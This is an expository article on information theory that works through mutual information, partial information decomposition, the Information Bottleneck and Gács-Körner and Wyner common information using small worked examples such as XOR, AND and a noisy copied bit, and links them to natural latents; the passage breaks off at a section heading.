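# The Information Bottleneck, partial information decomposition and natural latents: measuring what variables share

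## Entropy, mutual information and five small examples

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits and how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers in several fields have built on it to ask what two variables have in common and whether the common part can itself be a variable.

In a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, two regions some distance apart contain molecules with different positions and velocities, but measuring either region gives nearly the same temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about one region by studying the other. Both statements are only approximately true, as is usual outside textbook examples.

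Theorists of concepts care about what variables share because two agents, human or AI, can predict the same observations but explain them with different internal variables. Whether a concept in one agent's model has a counterpart in the other's depends on what the parts of the world share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a variable with both properties of temperature a natural latent. They prove that it is a function of the variables in any other model that makes the same predictions, provided those variables account for all the dependence between the parts.

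### The basic quantities

Five quantities carry most of the work. Logarithms to base 2 give them in bits.

- Entropy, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), is the average number of bits that a description of X needs. A fair coin has 1 bit.
- Conditional entropy, H(X|Y) = Σ p(y) H(X|Y=y), is the number of bits that a description of X still needs for someone who knows Y.
- Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the number of bits that knowing Y saves, on average, in describing X.
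- Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), is the same saving for someone who already knows Z.
- KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)], is the average number of extra bits that it costs to describe draws from p with a code built for q.

Researchers agree on these definitions for one and two variables. *Multivariate information measures* (Timme, Alford and colleagues, 2011), a review for experimenters, reports that the measures different groups have developed for three or more variables differ in subtle but significant ways.

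Mutual information is symmetric and equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y), where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is also the KL divergence between the joint distribution p(x,y) and the product p(x)p(y), so it measures the average number of extra bits needed to encode the pair if two dependent variables are treated as independent. Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, interpret it more practically using a theorem of Slepian and Wolf. Two people each observe one variable, compress their observations without communicating, and send them to the same receiver. Over long sequences, the two messages together need only H(X,Y) bits per observation, as few as if one person had observed both variables. Mutual information is the number of bits this saves per observation compared with H(X) + H(Y), the total needed if each message had to be decoded separately.

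H(Y|X) = 0 exactly when X determines Y, and I(X;Y|Z) = 0 exactly when X and Y are independent given Z. In an idealised gas, the temperature T would satisfy both conditions for regions X1 and X2, with H(T|X1) = H(T|X2) = 0 and I(X1;X2|T) = 0.

The chain rule splits a joint quantity into a sum. For entropy, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), where H(X) is the information needed to describe X and H(Y|X) is the further information needed to describe Y once X is known. For mutual information, I(X1,X2;Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y|X1), where the first term is the information X1 gives about Y and the second is what X2 adds once X1 is known.

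The notation X – Y – Z denotes a Markov chain, meaning that X and Z are independent given Y. Typically, Z is computed from Y alone, perhaps with noise. The data processing inequality is I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), so processing Y cannot add information about X. The proof uses the chain rule to expand I(X;Y,Z) in both orders: I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). On the left, I(X;Z|Y) is zero because X and Z are independent given Y. On the right, I(X;Y|Z) is at least zero, so I(X;Z) cannot exceed I(X;Y).

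Suppose Q is a function of X1 and also a function of X2. Since Q can be computed from X2 alone, X1 – X2 – Q is a Markov chain, and the data processing inequality gives I(X1;Q) ≤ I(X1;X2). Since X1 determines Q, I(X1;Q) = H(Q). So a variable that can be computed exactly from either X1 or X2 alone has no more entropy than the mutual information between them, and may have much less.

### Five test distributions

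The first two test distributions have two variables each. The other three add a target Y, which the sources X1 and X2 carry information about. In all three, the sources are independent fair bits.

| Distribution | Construction | I(X1;X2) | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit | X1 = (S,A), X2 = (S,B), with S, A, B independent fair bits | 1 | – | – | – |
| Noisy copy | X1 is a fair bit; X2 is X1 flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.531 | – | – | – |
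| XOR | Y = 1 if X1 and X2 differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | Y = 1 if X1 and X2 are both 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 |
| Two-bit copy | Y = (X1,X2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the first row, the shared bit, each variable has 2 bits of entropy and the pair has 3, so the mutual information is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 bit. In the second row, the noisy copy, knowing X1 leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about X2, which is the entropy of a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

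Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh (2020) explain XOR with two coin flips in *Bits and Pieces*. The target is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they do not, so the odds start at 1:1. Someone who learns that the first coin came up heads still faces two equally likely outcomes, heads-heads and heads-tails, one for each value of the target, so the odds remain 1:1. Someone who sees both coins knows the target. Information about a target that the sources provide only when taken together is called synergy, and in XOR all the information about the target is synergy.

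For AND, the target is 1 in a quarter of cases, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. The target must be 0 when X1 is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X1 is 1. Knowing X1 therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty, so X1 supplies 0.311 bits. By the chain rule, X2 then adds the remaining 0.5 bits, more than the 0.311 it supplies alone.

The two inputs of AND, X1 and X2, are independent, so they share no information with each other. But a 0 on either input gives the same information about the target, namely that it is also 0. In *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information*, Harder and colleagues (2012) call this mechanistic redundancy, because it comes from the way the gate computes its output. They use source redundancy for overlap that already appears in the mutual information between the inputs. A search for a variable that X1 and X2 share, without reference to a target,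 therefore finds only a constant here, while a search for redundancy about the target may well find some.

In the two-bit copy, each source supplies 1 bit about the target, and the two bits are different. Griffith and Koch (2012) use this example in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* to warn that two sources can supply the same amount of information about a target without supplying any of the same information.

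### A number that names no variable

In the shared-bit example, the 1 bit of mutual information corresponds to an identifiable variable, S. Either side alone determines S, and the two sides are independent given S.

In the noisy copy, X1 and X2 have 0.531 bits of mutual information, but any variable that can be computed from X1 alone and also from X2 alone has zero entropy. Suppose one person sees X1, another sees X2, and each computes a label so that the two labels always agree. X1 = 0 sometimes occurs with X2 = 0 and sometimes with X2 = 1, so both values of X2 must get the same label as X1 = 0. The same holds for X1 = 1, so every value gets the same label, and the label has zero entropy. The two people would still save 0.531 bits per pair when compressing their observations.

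Banerjee and Griffith make the point more generally, drawing on a little-known note by Shannon. He treated two variables as the same information whenever each determines the other, grouped them into classes on that basis, and ordered the classes by which determines which. Two sources can have equal entropy and still fall in different classes. The joint information of two variables is a class in this order, but their mutual information in general does not correspond to any class.

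A theory of shared concepts therefore needs more than a large I(X1;X2). It has to produce a variable and specify how nearly each side determines it and how much dependence between the sides remains after conditioning on it.

### Three variables and co-information

A natural thought is that a three-way version of mutual information would do better. The usual candidate is co-information:

I(X1;X2;Y) = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|Y) = I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y).

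Co-information is symmetric in its three variables. Older papers often use interaction information, which Timme and colleagues trace to McGill. For three variables it has the opposite sign, so it helps to check which convention a paper follows.

In the second form, co-information is the information about Y in X1 plus the information about Y in X2, minus the joint amount I(X1,X2;Y). Information that both sources supply is counted twice in the sum and once in the joint amount, so one copy remains after the subtraction. Information that requires both sources together is missing from the sum but present in the joint amount, so it gets a minus sign. Information that only one source supplies cancels. Co-information is therefore redundancy minus synergy. Williams and Beer (2010) derived this identity in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* from partial information decomposition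 (PID), their proposal for measuring the parts separately.

For XOR the result is −1 bit. X1 and X2 are independent, but once Y is known, either one determines the other. A Venn diagram cannot show a region of size −1, and Banerjee and Griffith identify the set rule that fails here as distributivity, under which the overlap of Y with the union of two sets equals the union of its overlaps with each. In XOR, Y shares no information with X1 or X2 alone, but the pair determines it completely. *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (2024) bases an account of synergy on this failure, and adds that combining the sources does not create the extra bit, because the joint entropy of the variables already contained it.

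AND has a co-information of −0.189 bits, which gives the difference between redundancy and synergy but not the amount of either. Neither source supplies more than 0.311 bits, so the redundancy could be anywhere from 0 to 0.311 bits. The synergy is 0.189 bits larger, so it could be anywhere from 0.189 to 0.5 bits. Griffith and Koch gave essentially this range for the synergy and regarded the exact split as unsettled.

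Researchers, particularly neuroscientists, long took one sign of the co-information to mean that a system was synergistic and the other to mean that it was redundant, as if no system could be both. Lizier, Bertschinger and colleagues (2018), in *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from Multi-Source Interactions*, credit PID with overturning that reading. The two-bit copy, which they describe as perhaps the most controversial example in the field, has zero co-information. This fits a system with no redundancy and no synergy as well as it fits one with 1 bit of each.

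Co-information can also be 0 when almost everyone would agree that redundancy and synergy are both large. Take the shared-bit example, X1 = (S,A) and X2 = (S,B), and let the target be Y = (S, A XOR B). Each source alone determines S, but only the two together determine A XOR B, so there is 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, and the co-information is 0. Griffith and Koch call this example RdnXor, and Banerjee and Griffith use the same distribution under other labels.

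With more variables the sign itself stops helping. Williams and Beer compare two systems with three sources. In one, the target is 1 when an odd number of three independent fair bits are 1, so that nobody can say anything about the target without all three sources. In the other, all three sources are copies of the target. The four-way interaction information is +1 bit in both, the same value for pure synergy and for pure redundancy. (With four variables the two sign conventions agree, so co-information is no better.)

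*Multivariate Dependence Beyond Shannon Information* (James and Crutchfield, 2016) shows that no combination of entropies can separate the cases, using a pair of distributions called triadic and dyadic. The triadic one is the example just given, with target (S, A XOR B). The dyadic one has the same sources but takes (A, B) as the target, so X1 supplies A, X2 supplies B, and S doesn't help predict it. In both distributions, each variable has 2 bits of entropy, each pair has 3, and all three together have 3. Every quantity defined so far is a sum or difference of such entropies, so each has the same value in both distributions.

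*Higher-Order Interactions and Their Duals Reveal Synergy and Logical Dependence beyond Shannon-Information* (2022) distinguishes the two with a different kind of measure, a three-way interaction that is zero for the dyadic distribution and negative for the triadic one. PID also distinguishes them, but the same paper reports an objection from James and Crutchfield that it does so only after someone chooses one variable as the output. The objection is fair for these two distributions, because any of the three variables could change places with any other. It has much less force for a logic gate or a neuron, where one variable is plainly the output. Two regions of a gas have no output, so one can only ask what the regions share.

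## The Information Bottleneck

Given the joint distribution of two variables, the Information Bottleneck compresses one of them into a third variable that keeps as much information as possible about the other. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a way to define which part of a signal is relevant. In speech, one of their examples, a transcript has far less entropy than the sound wave, so someone who needs only the words can compress a recording much further than someone who needs the sound. Someone who wants to recognise the speaker has to keep different features of the same recording.

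Rate distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, needs a distortion function that specifies in advance how much each error matters. Nobody knows the right function for speech, so Tishby and colleagues replaced it with a second variable, such as the transcript or the speaker's name. A feature of the sound is relevant to the extent that it helps predict that variable.

### The objective

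Let X be the variable to compress, Y the variable that defines relevance and T the compressed version. T may depend on X, with or without added noise, but it has no other access to Y, so T – X – Y is a Markov chain. The method looks for the conditional distribution p(t|x) that minimises

I(T;X) − β I(T;Y).

The first term is the number of bits T keeps about X, and it raises the objective. The second is the number of bits T supplies about Y. The parameter β sets how many bits about X one bit about Y is worth, so keeping a further detail of X lowers the objective if it adds fewer than β bits about X for each bit it adds about Y. Papers differ in which term they multiply. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, multiply I(T;X), so their multiplier corresponds to 1/β and a large value means strong compression.

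When β is at most 1, a constant T is optimal. *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables* (2026) gives the proof. By the data processing inequality, I(T;Y) is at most I(T;X), so the objective is at least (1 − β) I(T;X). This bound is never negative, and a constant T makes the objective zero.

Given X, T carries no further information about Y, so the chain rule gives I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T). Since I(X;Y) is fixed, minimising the objective is the same as minimising I(T;X) + β I(X;Y|T). T is a mediator if X and Y are independent given T, meaning I(X;Y|T) = 0. With a large β, the bottleneck therefore amounts to a search for a near-mediator with small I(T;X), computed from X. Tishby and colleagues caution that T is a summary of X and not a hidden variable in a model of how the data arose.

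According to the survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020), intuition rather than a coding problem seems to have motivated the use of mutual information for both terms, and the coding interpretation came later. In that interpretation, a sender observes a long run of X and sends a limited number of bits per observation. The receiver then gives a probability forecast for each Y, and the penalty is log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability the forecast gave to the true value. If the sender can send I(T;X) bits per observation, the receiver can reduce the average penalty to H(Y) − I(T;Y).

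### The iterative algorithm

Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives three equations that the best T must satisfy together:

- p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β)
- p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)
- p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t)

Z(x,β) only makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1, and the divergence in the exponent is in natural units (bits times 0.693). p(y|x) is the forecast about Y from someone who sees x, and p(y|t) is the forecast from someone who sees only the label t. Each x therefore goes mostly to labels whose forecasts resemble its own, and this tendency strengthens as β grows. The factor p(t) gives more probability to labels that are already common. Tishby and colleagues derived the KL divergence as the measure of distortion instead of choosing it in advance. It appears in the derivation because I(X;Y|T) equals the average divergence between the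 two forecasts.

The equations are circular, since each needs the results of the others. The algorithm solves them by repetition, in an order that Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, set out clearly:

1. Choose a starting p(t|x), with as many labels as X has values.
2. Compute p(t) and then p(y|t) from it.
3. Use both to compute a new p(t|x) from the exponential formula.
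4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Each update minimises I(T;X) plus β times the average divergence over one distribution, with the other two held fixed. The total never rises and cannot fall below zero, so the process converges. It may converge to a suboptimal solution, because the total is convex in each distribution separately but not in all three together, and Tishby and colleagues do not claim that the solution is unique. Wu, Fischer and colleagues prove in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) that a constant T satisfies the equations at every β, so an algorithm that starts with a constant T stays there. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) notes more generally that some solutions of the equations are suboptimal. A label whose probability reaches zero also never returns, which is why one starts with many labels.

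It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Strouse and Schwab reported that the starting point did not seem to affect their results, but *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026) uses many random starts and keeps the run with the highest mutual information.

### The curve and its end point

The bottleneck curve plots the largest achievable I(T;Y) for each limit on I(T;X). By the data processing inequality, it stays on or below the diagonal and never rises above I(X;Y). The curve is also concave. Given two versions of T on the curve, we can choose between them by tossing a biased coin and record the result as part of the new T. Its I(T;X) and I(T;Y) are then weighted averages of the original values, so the curve cannot fall below the straight line between the two points.

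Where the curve is smooth, β corresponds to the point with slope 1/β. The data processing inequality limits the slope to at most 1, although Tishby and colleagues wrote that the curve leaves the origin with infinite slope.

The curve stops rising when T contains all the information X has about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Such a T is a sufficient statistic of X for Y. Then I(X;Y|T) = 0, so all x that can produce the same t have the same forecast p(y|x). Every sufficient statistic therefore determines the forecast and carries at least as much information about X as the forecast does. The map from x to p(y|x) is the minimal sufficient statistic, and its entropy is the value of I(T;X) where the curve stops rising.

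*Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* (Armstrong, 2026) proves that replacing X with any sufficient statistic Z leaves the whole curve unchanged, including the parts where T loses information about Y. The proof takes any p(t|x) and averages it over all the x that share a value of Z. This leaves I(T;Y) unchanged and lowers I(T;X) by exactly I(T;X|Z), the information T held about differences in X that are irrelevant to Y. Harremoës and Tishby had sketched the idea for finite alphabets in 2007. The theorem requires exact sufficiency and gives no bound for a statistic that is only nearly sufficient.

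Accounts of the method, including *On the Information Bottleneck for Stable Variables*, often describe T as becoming a copy of X as β grows. By Armstrong's theorem, this happens only if every x gives a different forecast. In that case X has no simpler sufficient statistic, and any compression loses information about Y. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of self-supervised learning, presents the bottleneck as a relaxation for such distributions, which it considers the majority.

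### The shared bit and the noisy copy

In the shared bit example, let X = (S,A) and Y = (S,B). The forecast p(y|x) depends only on S, so S is the minimal sufficient statistic. B is independent of everything else, so I(T;Y) = I(T;S) for any T. For a given I(T;X) up to 1 bit, the best T uses only S, which makes I(T;Y) equal to I(T;X). The curve is therefore a straight line from (0,0) to (1,1). It is flat after that, because keeping A as well adds another bit to I(T;X) without increasing I(T;Y). T is constant for β below 1 and equals S for β above 1.

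The bottleneck behaves differently for the noisy copy, which has no exact shared variable. Let X be the fair bit and Y the copy, flipped with probability p = 0.1. The optimal T is X flipped with some probability δ, so T differs from Y with probability q = p + δ − 2pδ. If h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x, then I(T;X) = 1 − h(δ) and I(T;Y) = 1 − h(q). Armstrong derives these formulas, and Mrs. Gerber's lemma, a result in information theory, shows that no other T with the same I(T;X) has a higher I(T;Y).

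One round of the algorithm turns δ into a new value δ′ with

ln[(1−δ′)/δ′] = β(1−2p) ln[(1−q)/q].

With β = 2 and a starting value of δ = 0.3, successive rounds give 0.257, 0.212 and 0.169, and δ eventually settles at 0.054. With β = 1.5, the same start gives 0.311, and further rounds move δ towards 0.5, where T is pure noise. If T agrees with X with probability ½ + ε, for small ε, the formula gives a probability of about ½ + β(1−2p)²ε after the next round. The agreement therefore grows only if β exceeds the threshold 1/(1−2p)², which is 1.5625 for p = 0.1.

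| β | δ | I(T;X) | I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.292 | 0.129 | 0.081 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.696 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.949 | 0.517 |
| limit of large β | 0 | 1 | 0.531 |

As β rises above the threshold, T smoothly goes from carrying no information about X to being an increasingly accurate copy of it, but some noise remains at every finite β. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) reports a threshold near β = 1.6 in a numerical run on a channel with the same noise.

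Wu and colleagues study such thresholds in general. The threshold is the inverse of the largest ratio I(T;Y)/I(T;X) that any T can approach, and this ratio is the curve's slope at the origin. They trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones after flipping 20 per cent of the labels, and the networks learned nothing until β reached 3.25. The noisy-copy formula gives a threshold of 2.78 if the classes are balanced and the image determines the true digit. Some gap is unsurprising because the networks only approximate the true mutual informations. With more label noise, learning can start as late as β ≈ 500.

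### Gaussian, deterministic and variational versions

If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the problem has a closed-form solution, which Chechik and colleagues found in 2005. The optimal T is a linear projection of X plus Gaussian noise. The projection uses the canonical correlation directions, which pair the components of X and Y so that each component correlates only with its partner. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (2026) gives the solution in a form where a direction with correlation ρ enters T when β passes 1/ρ² and then has squared weight (βρ² − 1)/(1 − ρ²). The noisy copy follows the same rule, with a correlation of 1 − 2p = 0.8 between its two bits. The number of directions in T increases in steps as β rises, but each new direction starts with weight zero.

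Strouse and Schwab replace I(T;X) with H(T), the average number of bits needed to store T. Since I(T;X) = H(T) − H(T|X), noise in the map from X to T lowers the original penalty for a given H(T), but not theirs. Their solution produces hard clusters by assigning each x to the single label t with the highest value of ln p(t) − β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)]. In the noisy copy, this rules out the intermediate versions of T and leaves only a constant and X itself. T switches from the constant to X at β = 1/0.531 ≈ 1.88.

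Alemi and colleagues made the method usable for images and other data too large for tables of probabilities. They replace both informations with bounds. A second network guesses Y from T, and its accuracy gives a lower bound on I(T;Y). A fixed distribution r(t) stands in for the true p(t), which gives an upper bound on I(T;X). The map from X to T is a network that outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, so ordinary gradient descent can train the whole system. On the MNIST handwritten digits, their method cut the error of a standard network from 1.38 to 1.13 per cent, at a setting equivalent to β = 1000. They present this as evidence of a decent regulariser and not as a record. (Whether ordinary training compresses in the same sense is a separate dispute, which depends on how one estimates mutual information in a network.)

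### When the curve is straight

In the shared-bit example, no β makes the bottleneck select a T with half a bit of information about S. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that the same failure occurs whenever Y is a function of X, as in many classification tasks, where each training image has one correct label. In these cases, the curve rises along the diagonal until I(T;Y) reaches H(Y), then stays flat. For β above 1, the objective is at least (1 − β) I(T;Y), which is at least (1 − β) H(Y). T = Y attains this bound, so every β above 1 selects the corner where the curve becomes flat. At β = 1, all points on the diagonal tie.

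This result applies to XOR, AND and the two-bit copy if X is the pair of sources (X1,X2), and the bottleneck returns T = Y in each case. Because it treats the pair as a single input, it cannot separate redundancy from synergy. Kolchinsky later addressed this limitation with a bottleneck designed for PID.

To reach the rest of the curve, Kolchinsky and colleagues square the I(T;X) term and maximise I(T;Y) − λ I(T;X)². Let F(r) be the height of the curve at I(T;X) = r. The original objective is optimal where the slope F′(r) equals 1/β, which on a straight segment holds either everywhere or nowhere. The squared objective is optimal where F′(r)/(2r) = λ. On a concave curve, F′(r) never increases as r grows, while 2r always does, so the ratio strictly decreases and only one r can match a given λ. In the shared-bit example, the slope is 1 up to the corner, which gives r = 1/(2λ), so λ = 1 gives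 half a bit. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) shows that any increasing, strictly convex function of I(T;X) works as well as the square.

The repair determines how many bits T keeps, but it doesn't determine T uniquely. For example, T can keep half a bit about S by equaling S half the time and being blank otherwise, or by being a copy of S that is flipped with probability 0.11. Both lie on the curve. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that whenever Y is a function of X, a T of the first kind exists at every point on the diagonal. Such a T is optimal but useless as a description of the input, because it gives either the full answer or nothing.

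They tested both objectives on MNIST with a network that passes each image through a layer of two noisy units. The original objective produced only three solutions: one that kept about 11.5 bits about the image, one with a cluster for each digit, and one that kept no information. The squared objective produced solutions with ten, six, three and one clusters as λ rose, but the groupings were arbitrary. One three-cluster solution gave 1 and 7 a cluster each and merged the other eight digits, and repeated runs at the same setting merged different digits. This is a bigger problem than the failure of β for the hope that optimal compression would single out natural categories, because the objective depends only on the number of bits, which stays the same when digits of equal frequency are swapped between clusters.

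The problem persists with small amounts of noise. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that if Y is within ε of being a function of X, all solutions lie within about ε log(1/ε) of the corner. The curve can also be straight when there is a lot of noise. Suppose Y equals X with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise a blank. The curve is then a line of slope 1 − ε, and T changes from empty to a full copy of X at the single value β = 1/(1 − ε). The noisy copy has a strictly concave curve because every value of Y is possible with every value of X.

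### Hardness and the choices left to the user

Exact curves are known for only a few families, including the noisy copy, functions of X, erasures and Gaussians. Bruno and Vaccaro (2026) explain why in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*. They prove that computing the optimal value is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for every distribution unless P = NP. Approximating the value to within an error that shrinks slightly faster than one over the number of values of X is also NP-hard.

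The proof turns a graph into a bottleneck problem. X is a randomly chosen directed edge, and Y is one of its two endpoints, also picked at random. The best T groups edges that belong to the same clique, a set of vertices that are all connected to one another. Finding the optimum would therefore reveal whether the graph has a clique of a given size, which is a classic NP-complete problem. The proof first covers β = 2, the value at which the objective also serves as a score for natural latents, and then extends to every fixed rational β above 1. The result concerns the worst case and leaves open how hard typical data are, but tuning the iterative algorithm cannot guarantee that it finds the optimum.

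Even with a perfect solver, someone has to choose β and Y. The theory doesn't single out a correct β, and Tishby and colleagues recommended trying a range. The choice of Y matters more. If X = (S,A), the minimal sufficient statistic is S when Y = (S,B) and A when Y = A. Two agents who observe the same X but want to predict different things therefore need not arrive at the same T.

The method also treats its two variables differently, compressing one and using the other only to judge relevance. For example, the two variables could be an AND gate's first input, X1, and its output. At the end point, compressing X1 to predict the output requires 1 bit, while compressing the output to predict X1 requires 0.811 bits. In both cases, the compressed variable provides 0.311 bits of information about the other variable.

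In the noisy copy example, compressing X takes as many bits as compressing Y, but the resulting variables differ. At β = 2, T contains 0.289 bits about X that Y does not supply, so Y alone does not determine T. If one person compresses X at this setting and another independently compresses Y, their labels will disagree about 18 per cent of the time. In the shared bit example, both would arrive at S.

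## Common information as defined by Gács and Körner and by Wyner

When two people each ran the bottleneck on their own side of the noisy copy, their labels disagreed about 18 per cent of the time. Gács and Körner (1973) considered only labels on which two such people always agree, and asked how detailed such a label can be. Wyner (1975), in *The common information of two dependent random variables*, dropped the requirement of agreement and asked how small a variable can be while still accounting for all the dependence between the two sides. Both quantities are called common information.

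Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, introduce the two ideas with everyday examples. In the first, two vision systems at a road junction use different labels, so one outputs "car" where the other outputs "sedan" or "SUV". Each can compute "light vehicle" from its own output, and the results always match. In the second, two microphones record the same speaker. Each adds its own noise, so neither recording determines the voice exactly, but the recordings are independent given the voice. In the theory of natural latents, a variable like "light vehicle" is a redund and a variable like the voice is a mediator.

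### The largest common function

Gács-Körner common information is the largest entropy H(Q) of any variable Q that is a function of X1 and also a function of X2. A simple graph gives the answer:

1. Draw a node for every value of X1 and a node for every value of X2.
2. Join x1 to x2 if the two ever occur together, meaning p(x1,x2) > 0.
3. Find the connected components, and let J be the component that contains the observed pair.

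Every value of X1 lies in exactly one component, so X1 determines J, and so does X2. Any other common function must have the same value at both ends of every edge, and therefore throughout each component, so it is a function of J. The common information is therefore H(J), and the best label is unique up to renaming its values. The graph comes from Gács and Körner, according to *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025).

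In the shared bit, values of X1 that begin with S = 0 occur only with values of X2 that begin with 0, and likewise for S = 1. This gives two components with probability ½ each, so J equals S and the common information is 1 bit. In the noisy copy, all four pairs of values occur, so there is one component and the common information is zero. It is also zero for XOR, AND and the two-bit copy, because the two sources in each are independent.

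Gács and Körner proved that two people do no better by collecting more noisy copies, even a thousand each, and looking for a statistic of the whole run on which they almost always agree. In the formulation of *Chain Independence and Common Information* (Makarychev and Makarychev, 2012), which gives a new proof, they can extract common information from the two sequences only if the joint probability table is a block matrix, meaning that the graph has several components.

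Witsenhausen later found an equivalent test based on the maximal correlation, which is the largest correlation that any function of X1 can have with any function of X2. For finite variables, the Gács-Körner value is positive exactly when the maximal correlation is 1. In the noisy copy, the maximal correlation is 1 − 2p = 0.8. The test also applies to two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, whose maximal correlation is |ρ|. Their Gács-Körner value is therefore zero unless they are perfectly correlated, however large their mutual information.

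### The smallest mediator

Wyner's common information is

C(X1;X2) = min I(X1,X2;W), over all W with I(X1;X2|W) = 0.

W may depend on both variables and may include noise. Setting W = X1 always qualifies, because X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known. W then carries H(X1) bits of information about the pair, which is 1 bit in the noisy copy.

Wyner found a cheaper mediator for that example. Let W be a fair bit, and let X1 and X2 each be a copy of W, flipped independently with probability a. The two copies differ when exactly one of them flips, which has probability 2a(1−a). Setting this equal to p gives a = (1 − √(1−2p))/2, or 0.0528 for p = 0.1. The pair has 1 + h(p) = 1.469 bits of entropy, and given W each variable still has h(a) = 0.298 bits. So

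C(X1;X2) = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a) = 0.873 bits.

X1 and X2 together do not determine this W. If they differ, W is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If both are 0, W still has a 0.3 per cent chance of being 1.

The bottleneck at large β also gives a near-mediator, but computes it from X1 alone. In this example, an exact mediator computed from X1 alone must contain the full bit, while Wyner's W contains 0.127 bits less because it uses both X1 and X2.

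### One network, two questions

Both measures concern the same communication network, which Gray and Wyner introduced. A sender observes long sequences of X1 and X2, then sends a common message to two receivers and a private message to each. The first receiver must reconstruct X1 and the second X2.

Any W gives a workable scheme with I(X1,X2;W) bits per observation in the common message and H(X1|W) and H(X2|W) bits in the private ones. The total is H(X1,X2) + I(X1;X2|W), which reaches its minimum, the joint entropy, exactly when W is a mediator. Wyner's measure is the size of the smallest common message that achieves this minimum. In the noisy copy, the common message takes 0.873 bits and each private message takes 0.298, which add up to the joint entropy of 1.469 bits.

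The first receiver gets a total of H(X1) + I(X2;W|X1) bits. The second term is waste, because this receiver doesn't need information about X2. Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript written in 1974, asked how large the common message can be if neither receiver gets any waste. W must then be independent of X2 given X1, and of X1 given X2. So if x1 and x2 can occur together, the distribution of W is the same given either value. The graph's edges join such pairs, so this distribution is the same for all values in a component. W is therefore J with noise added and carries at most H(J) bits about X1 and X2. W = J reaches this maximum, which is the Gács-Körner value.

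Suppose two people in separate rooms share a string of random bits, and use it to generate long sequences of X1 and X2 with the right joint distribution. Wyner's C(X1;X2) is also the number of shared bits they need per pair, if the error in the joint distribution only has to vanish as the sequences grow. For generating a single pair exactly, the related quantity is the common entropy, which is the minimum of H(W) instead of I(X1,X2;W) and is never smaller than C(X1;X2).

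### Why mutual information lies between them

As the first section showed, a common function Q has at most I(X1;X2) bits of entropy. The shortfall is I(X1;X2|Q), the dependence that Q leaves unexplained. For a mediator W, the chain rule gives

I(X1,X2;W) = I(X1;X2) + I(X1;W|X2) + I(X2;W|X1).

Neither of the last two terms can be negative, so Wyner's measure is at least I(X1;X2). The excess is the waste at the two receivers. In the noisy copy, the waste is 0.171 bits at each receiver, which accounts for the gap between I(X1;X2) at 0.531 bits and Wyner's measure at 0.873 bits. The ordering is therefore Gács-Körner ≤ I(X1;X2) ≤ Wyner.

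Ahlswede and Körner proved that if either inequality is an equality, both are. If Wyner's measure equals the mutual information, the best W causes no waste, so by the argument above it carries at most H(J) bits. The mutual information is then at most H(J), and since it cannot be less, the two are equal. Conversely, if H(J) equals the mutual information, X1 and X2 are independent given J, so J is a mediator of that size and Wyner's measure equals the mutual information too. All three quantities are equal exactly when X1 = (V,X1′) and X2 = (V,X2′), with X1′ and X2′ independent given V, as in the shared-bit example.

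Ahlswede and Körner objected to the name Wyner gave his quantity, arguing that nothing called common information should exceed the mutual information. They preferred "indecomposable entropy". They also thought it meaningless to ask which notion of common information is right, because the answer depends on the network. If a single receiver decodes both variables, the result is I(X1;X2) when the question is about waste and 0 when it is about the smallest common message. The objection to the name is reasonable, but it doesn't count against the quantity, because a variable that explains all the dependence may have to contain more bits than the two variables share.

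### One rare exception is enough

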